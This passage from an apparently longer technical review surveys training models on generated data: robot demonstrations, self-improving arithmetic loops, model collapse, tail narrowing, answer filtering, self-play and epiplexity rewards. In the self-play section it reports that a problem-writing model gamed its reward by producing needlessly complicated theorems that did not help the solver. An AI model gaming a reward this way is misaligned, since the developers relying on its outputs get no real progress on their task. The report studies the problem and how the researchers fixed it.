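of the gap. The true share would be lower if Qin and colleagues could have reached a higher score with more real demonstrations, and higher if the new positions are harder to reach.

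Most of the outside information came from the simulator, which supplied the positions and movements. The generator's earlier training also contributed, but it's hard to say how much. The main text describes a video model, but the appendix describes Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, with a separate step to make the frames consistent.

### Alternatives to generated demonstrations

Better simulated scenes may make translation less necessary. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) turns one video of a real scene into a simulated copy, then varies its objects, layout and tasks. It trains policies only on simulated demonstrations and tests them on real robots. Varying the objects improved average real-world success by 17%, varying the layout by 21%, and varying the tasks by 40%.

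A video model can also control the robot directly. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (Liang, Tokmakov et al., 2025) adds a small network that reads actions from the video model's internal activity as the model generates a video of the next few moments. With 50 human demonstrations per task, this method succeeded in 63% of trials on RoboCasa. DreamGen's best result on the same 24 tasks was 57.6%, using 300 demonstrations per task plus the 240,000 generated ones, though the test procedures may differ in detail. However, the video model has to run whenever the robot moves. Jang and colleagues kept DreamGen's video model separate from the policy because the best video models were too slow to run this way.

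## Language models trained on generated text and problems

Arithmetic is easier to work with than robot demonstrations because a program can write new problems of any length and check the answers exactly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small language model can learn to add longer numbers by training on its own answers. The same model is therefore both the generator and the downstream model.

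### Adding longer and longer numbers

The researchers first trained the model on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. They then repeated a loop:

1. A program writes 50,000 problems that are one digit longer than any so far.
2. The model answers them.
3. The researchers add the problems and answers to the training data without correcting them.
4. They train the model further, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.

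The loop works because a model trained on 16-digit sums can already solve most 17-digit ones. Accuracy was still nearly perfect at 100 digits, which closes almost the whole gap between any baseline and an oracle, since an oracle can't score above 100%.

In this version, the numbers are written backwards, units first, so each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on the last. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. When Lee and colleagues started with ordinary sums of up to 10 digits, the loop broke down within ten rounds.

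Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers began discarding any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because sums of equally long numbers differ in length by at most one digit.

Li and colleagues, who added an outside signal to the data processing inequality, argue that a loop without such a signal can only lose information about its task. Backwards addition improved without any filter, but this is consistent with their argument. Column addition has only 200 cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), and two million short sums contain all of them many times. The model already had the information and had to be trained to apply it to longer numbers. The loop also had outside help, since a program wrote the problems and the researchers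 decided how quickly to make them harder.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) used a similar loop on a task that requires following a chain of steps. The model started with chains of 5 steps and eventually followed chains of up to 160 steps almost perfectly.

### How errors build up

Suppose a model's accuracy on each new length is 99% of its accuracy on the previous one. After 60 rounds, accuracy falls to 55% of its starting value. At 99.9% per round, it falls only to 94%. Accuracy can fall faster in real loops because the model also learns from its wrong answers, which Lee and colleagues call an *error avalanche*.

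In experiments that deliberately added errors to the training data, the model tolerated some errors, and more of them in round 20 than in round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random answers. The model also memorised its mistakes, and its accuracy on problems it had once got wrong fell as training continued.

For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Different models rarely make the same mistake, although voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. Without filtering, accuracy on two six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds of training. Combining the vote with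 a length filter made it nearly perfect, and by round 31 the model could multiply nine-digit numbers.

Voting also worked for finding routes through mazes, where it extended the solvable length from 9 moves to 30. It did about as well as using a program to check the moves and the destination.

### When the next step is too large

The loop fails if the model can't generalise even slightly beyond its training data. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on ordinary addition with models trained on three- to seven-digit numbers. With the length filter, the models learned nine-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the next 15 rounds. Most of their answers to sums of ten or more digits were wrong but had a plausible length, so the filter kept them.

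Shin and colleagues had more success building long problems out of short ones. If the model can solve 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, a program can join these into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. In eight rounds, this extended the range to 23 digits, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

Joining sums gives a wrong answer when there is a carry between the parts. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, the program would produce 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. In the paper's main experiment, average accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits was 33.5% when the researchers kept such examples and 93.7% when they removed them. The model trained without them could still do sums with a carry at the join, perhaps because its training data included carries elsewhere.

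Another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, shows a limit that filtering can't fix. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the program takes the longer of the two original runs and answers four. Filtering out these strings removes the wrong answers, but it also leaves no joined example with a run longer than those in its parts. Average accuracy on longer strings reached 97.6%, which hid accuracy close to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than either original run.

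The same thing happened to a lesser degree when a language model learned to chain text-processing commands. The model had learned every command separately, but the generated chains included only some of them. Its accuracy was 88% on chains of the included commands and 46% on chains of the others. Training on the model's own attempts at whole chains, without joining, never produced accuracy above 11%.

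### Why plain sampling narrows

Most text has no rule that determines the next example, so developers often sample more text from a model. Repeating this can cause *model collapse*, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors accumulate and rare events disappear permanently, according to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026).

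Chance alone can cause the second problem. As with the overturned lorries, a dataset of 1,000 examples can easily miss a kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. If each later dataset of 1,000 examples comes from a generator that exactly copies the frequencies in the previous dataset, the rare kind has an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth dataset, and no later generator can bring it back. Adding enough real data in each round can prevent this.

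Selecting correct answers can make the narrowing worse. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024), language models solved mathematics problems several times each and were repeatedly retrained on their correct solutions. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Eight attempts at the easy problem produce four correct solutions on average, but eight at the hard one have a 15% chance of producing any. The next training set therefore consists mostly of problems the model could already solve. This gradual loss of difficult or unusual cases is known as *tail narrowing*.

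Most of the improvement came in the first round, and there was none after about the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, some models did worse than after ordinary training on the original solutions. Adding a human-written solution for every problem the model failed to solve raised performance. Ding and colleagues then tried hints, such as the final answer, part of a solution or feedback from a stronger model. Hints also help keep hard problems in the training set, but someone has to supply them.

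### Asking for unfamiliar examples

*GOLD* (Gholami, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrowing by giving the generator feedback on what is unfamiliar to the downstream model. The generator is LLaMA2-7B, and the downstream model is T5-base, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. In each round, the generator writes training examples based on a task description and three real examples, and the downstream model trains on the generated ones. The generator then writes a second batch that is meant to differ in topic and style.

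To find the unfamiliar examples in the second batch, the method computes an *energy score* from the downstream model's raw outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each possible answer:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x))

A higher score means the example is less familiar. Outputs of 5 and 1 give a score of −5.0, while outputs of 1 and 0.5 give −1.5. The method discards the highest-scoring examples as probable noise and puts the ones ranked just below into the next prompt, so that the generator writes similar examples. Because the score doesn't use the labels, a wrong label doesn't make an example more likely to be chosen.

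The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data for T5-base | Average accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 61.6% | 0% |
| + 3,000 generated examples, no feedback | 63.4% | 11% |
| + 3,000 generated examples, GOLD | 67.1% | 33% |
| + real training data for each task | 78.3% | 100% |

The feedback therefore tripled the benefit of the generated examples. However, the model's pre-training had already included real data for four of the six tasks. On one of the other two, GOLD raised accuracy only from 29.0% to 35.7%, when guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. GOLD also didn't check the generator's answers. On mathematics word problems, the model scored 25.3% with GOLD, less than half of the 53.7% it reached with real data.

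The test sets were also the standard ones for each task. "Out-of-distribution" in the paper's title refers to examples that differ from the previous generated batch, so the results don't show whether the method helps with a real distribution shift.

### Checking the answers

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied how much checking generated data can improve it. They trained a model to compute eigenvalues, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct one 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 most likely answers was that close 60.4% of the time. But the answer the model ranked as most likely was no more accurate than its first answer, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it.

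New models trained on up to ten million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. Keeping only the answers within 1% nearly doubled accuracy. The checker doesn't have to be perfect, though. If a share p of the answers is wrong, and the checker keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones when (1 − p)φ > pψ, or

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

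Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited training data reaches perfect accuracy if a checker keeps more correct answers than wrong ones. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are wrong, and the checker keeps all of the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, 20 correct and 16 wrong answers remain, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If more wrong answers than correct ones remain, the classifier gets everything wrong.

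In another experiment, they continued training several existing models on a million of the generator's answers. The table shows accuracy within 2%, first with the generator's top answers and then with the best of 50, apparently chosen by comparing them with the correct solution.

| Model that received the training | Before | After, top answers | After, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 66% | 61.6% | 74.1% |
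| Another model of similar accuracy | 62% | 62.1% | 82.6% |
| A much more accurate model | 93% | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| A barely trained model | 4% | 55.8% | 78.3% |
| A new model | – | 60.5% | 84.0% |

The researchers tried seven ways of choosing the answers, and the generator came last in six of them, including picking the best of 50. This may be because its own answers repeat mistakes it already tends to make, whereas another model makes different ones.

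Feng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helped only the model that was already more accurate than the generator, but they are comparing fine-tuning with training a new model from scratch. Fine-tuning left the more accurate model worse than it was before in every case, and often greatly improved the less accurate ones.

Choosing a checker is harder for ordinary text. When Llama-2 generated news summaries, selecting those to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability gave better training data than selecting with Llama-3, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. The best method compared each generated summary with a human-written one. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries, ranked this way, beat training on all the human-written summaries, but the ranking used those human-written summaries.

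### When a model also writes the problems

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a program wrote the problems and the model only answered them. In *self-play*, one model writes problems for another to solve, and both improve through training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

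Training started with 3,323 theorems. For each one a solver hadn't yet proved, a problem writer produced a related but easier theorem. The writer earned a reward when the solver proved the new theorem on some attempts but not most. In long runs with only this reward, the writer learned to produce needlessly complicated theorems. The share with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, and these theorems didn't help the solver prove the original ones.

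The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which judged whether each theorem was relevant and clearly stated. This kept the problems useful, and the projected final share of theorems solved was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts, but the solver had far more attempts, with eight per theorem in every round.

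Lean supplied information that none of the models had, because it could reject a convincing but invalid proof. The problem writer used the original theorems for direction, and the researchers had refined the guide's instructions after checking generated problems for flaws.

Self-play without an outside checker tends to stall sooner. R-Zero rewards the problem writer based on how consistently the solver answers each question. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, and that penalising questions similar to earlier ones kept performance rising for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that games avoid this stagnation because their rules verify each move, while natural-language questions have no equivalent check.

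Another obstacle is defining difficulty. Adding a digit makes a sum harder, but *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that difficulty has no clear definition when nobody can measure how often answers are correct. *SCOPE* (2026) brings in outside information by giving documents to the model that writes the tasks and the model that grades the answers, but not to the solver, which has to search for what it needs.

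### Rewarding text that a model can learn from

Another approach rewards the generator for text that a model can learn from, without checking whether the text is correct. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) base the reward on epiplexity, which, as mentioned earlier, measures how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it by the area between the learner's training loss curve and its final loss. Repetitive text scores low because the loss falls almost at once, and random text scores low because the loss never falls.

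Both the generator and the learner start as copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The generator writes a batch of text, the learner trains on it, and the researchers measure how much the learner's loss has fallen on a store B of all the generated text so far:

r = Σ [ log(1/P_before(x)) − log(1/P_after(x)) ], summed over x in B

Here P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the learner assigns to a text before and after training on the new batch. An update to the generator makes that batch more likely if r is above its recent average and less likely if r is below it. Using the whole store discourages text that teaches the learner only about the latest batch.

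The table shows the learner's *perplexity* on real web text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. It also shows the learner's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test's real examples.

| Source of the generated text | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| Generator trained with the epiplexity reward | 27.4 | 76.7 |
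| Generator rewarded for progress on the latest batch only | 29.0 | 76.3 |
| Generator rewarded for predictable text | 32.9 | 75.9 |

Every kind of generated text made the learner worse at predicting real text. Of the three rewards, the epiplexity reward did the least damage, but leaving the generator unchanged did less damage than any of them. The reward for predictable text led to heavy repetition, and the reward based on the latest batch pushed the generator toward noise.

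GLUE scores rose with all four sources, and the differences between sources were small compared with the variation between runs. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points gained with the epiplexity reward came from one test of grammatical judgement, on which the original GPT-2's score varied widely. Mixing in real text gave higher scores than generated text alone. When the generator and the learner started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the procedure barely changed GLUE scores, so the gain depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from real text.
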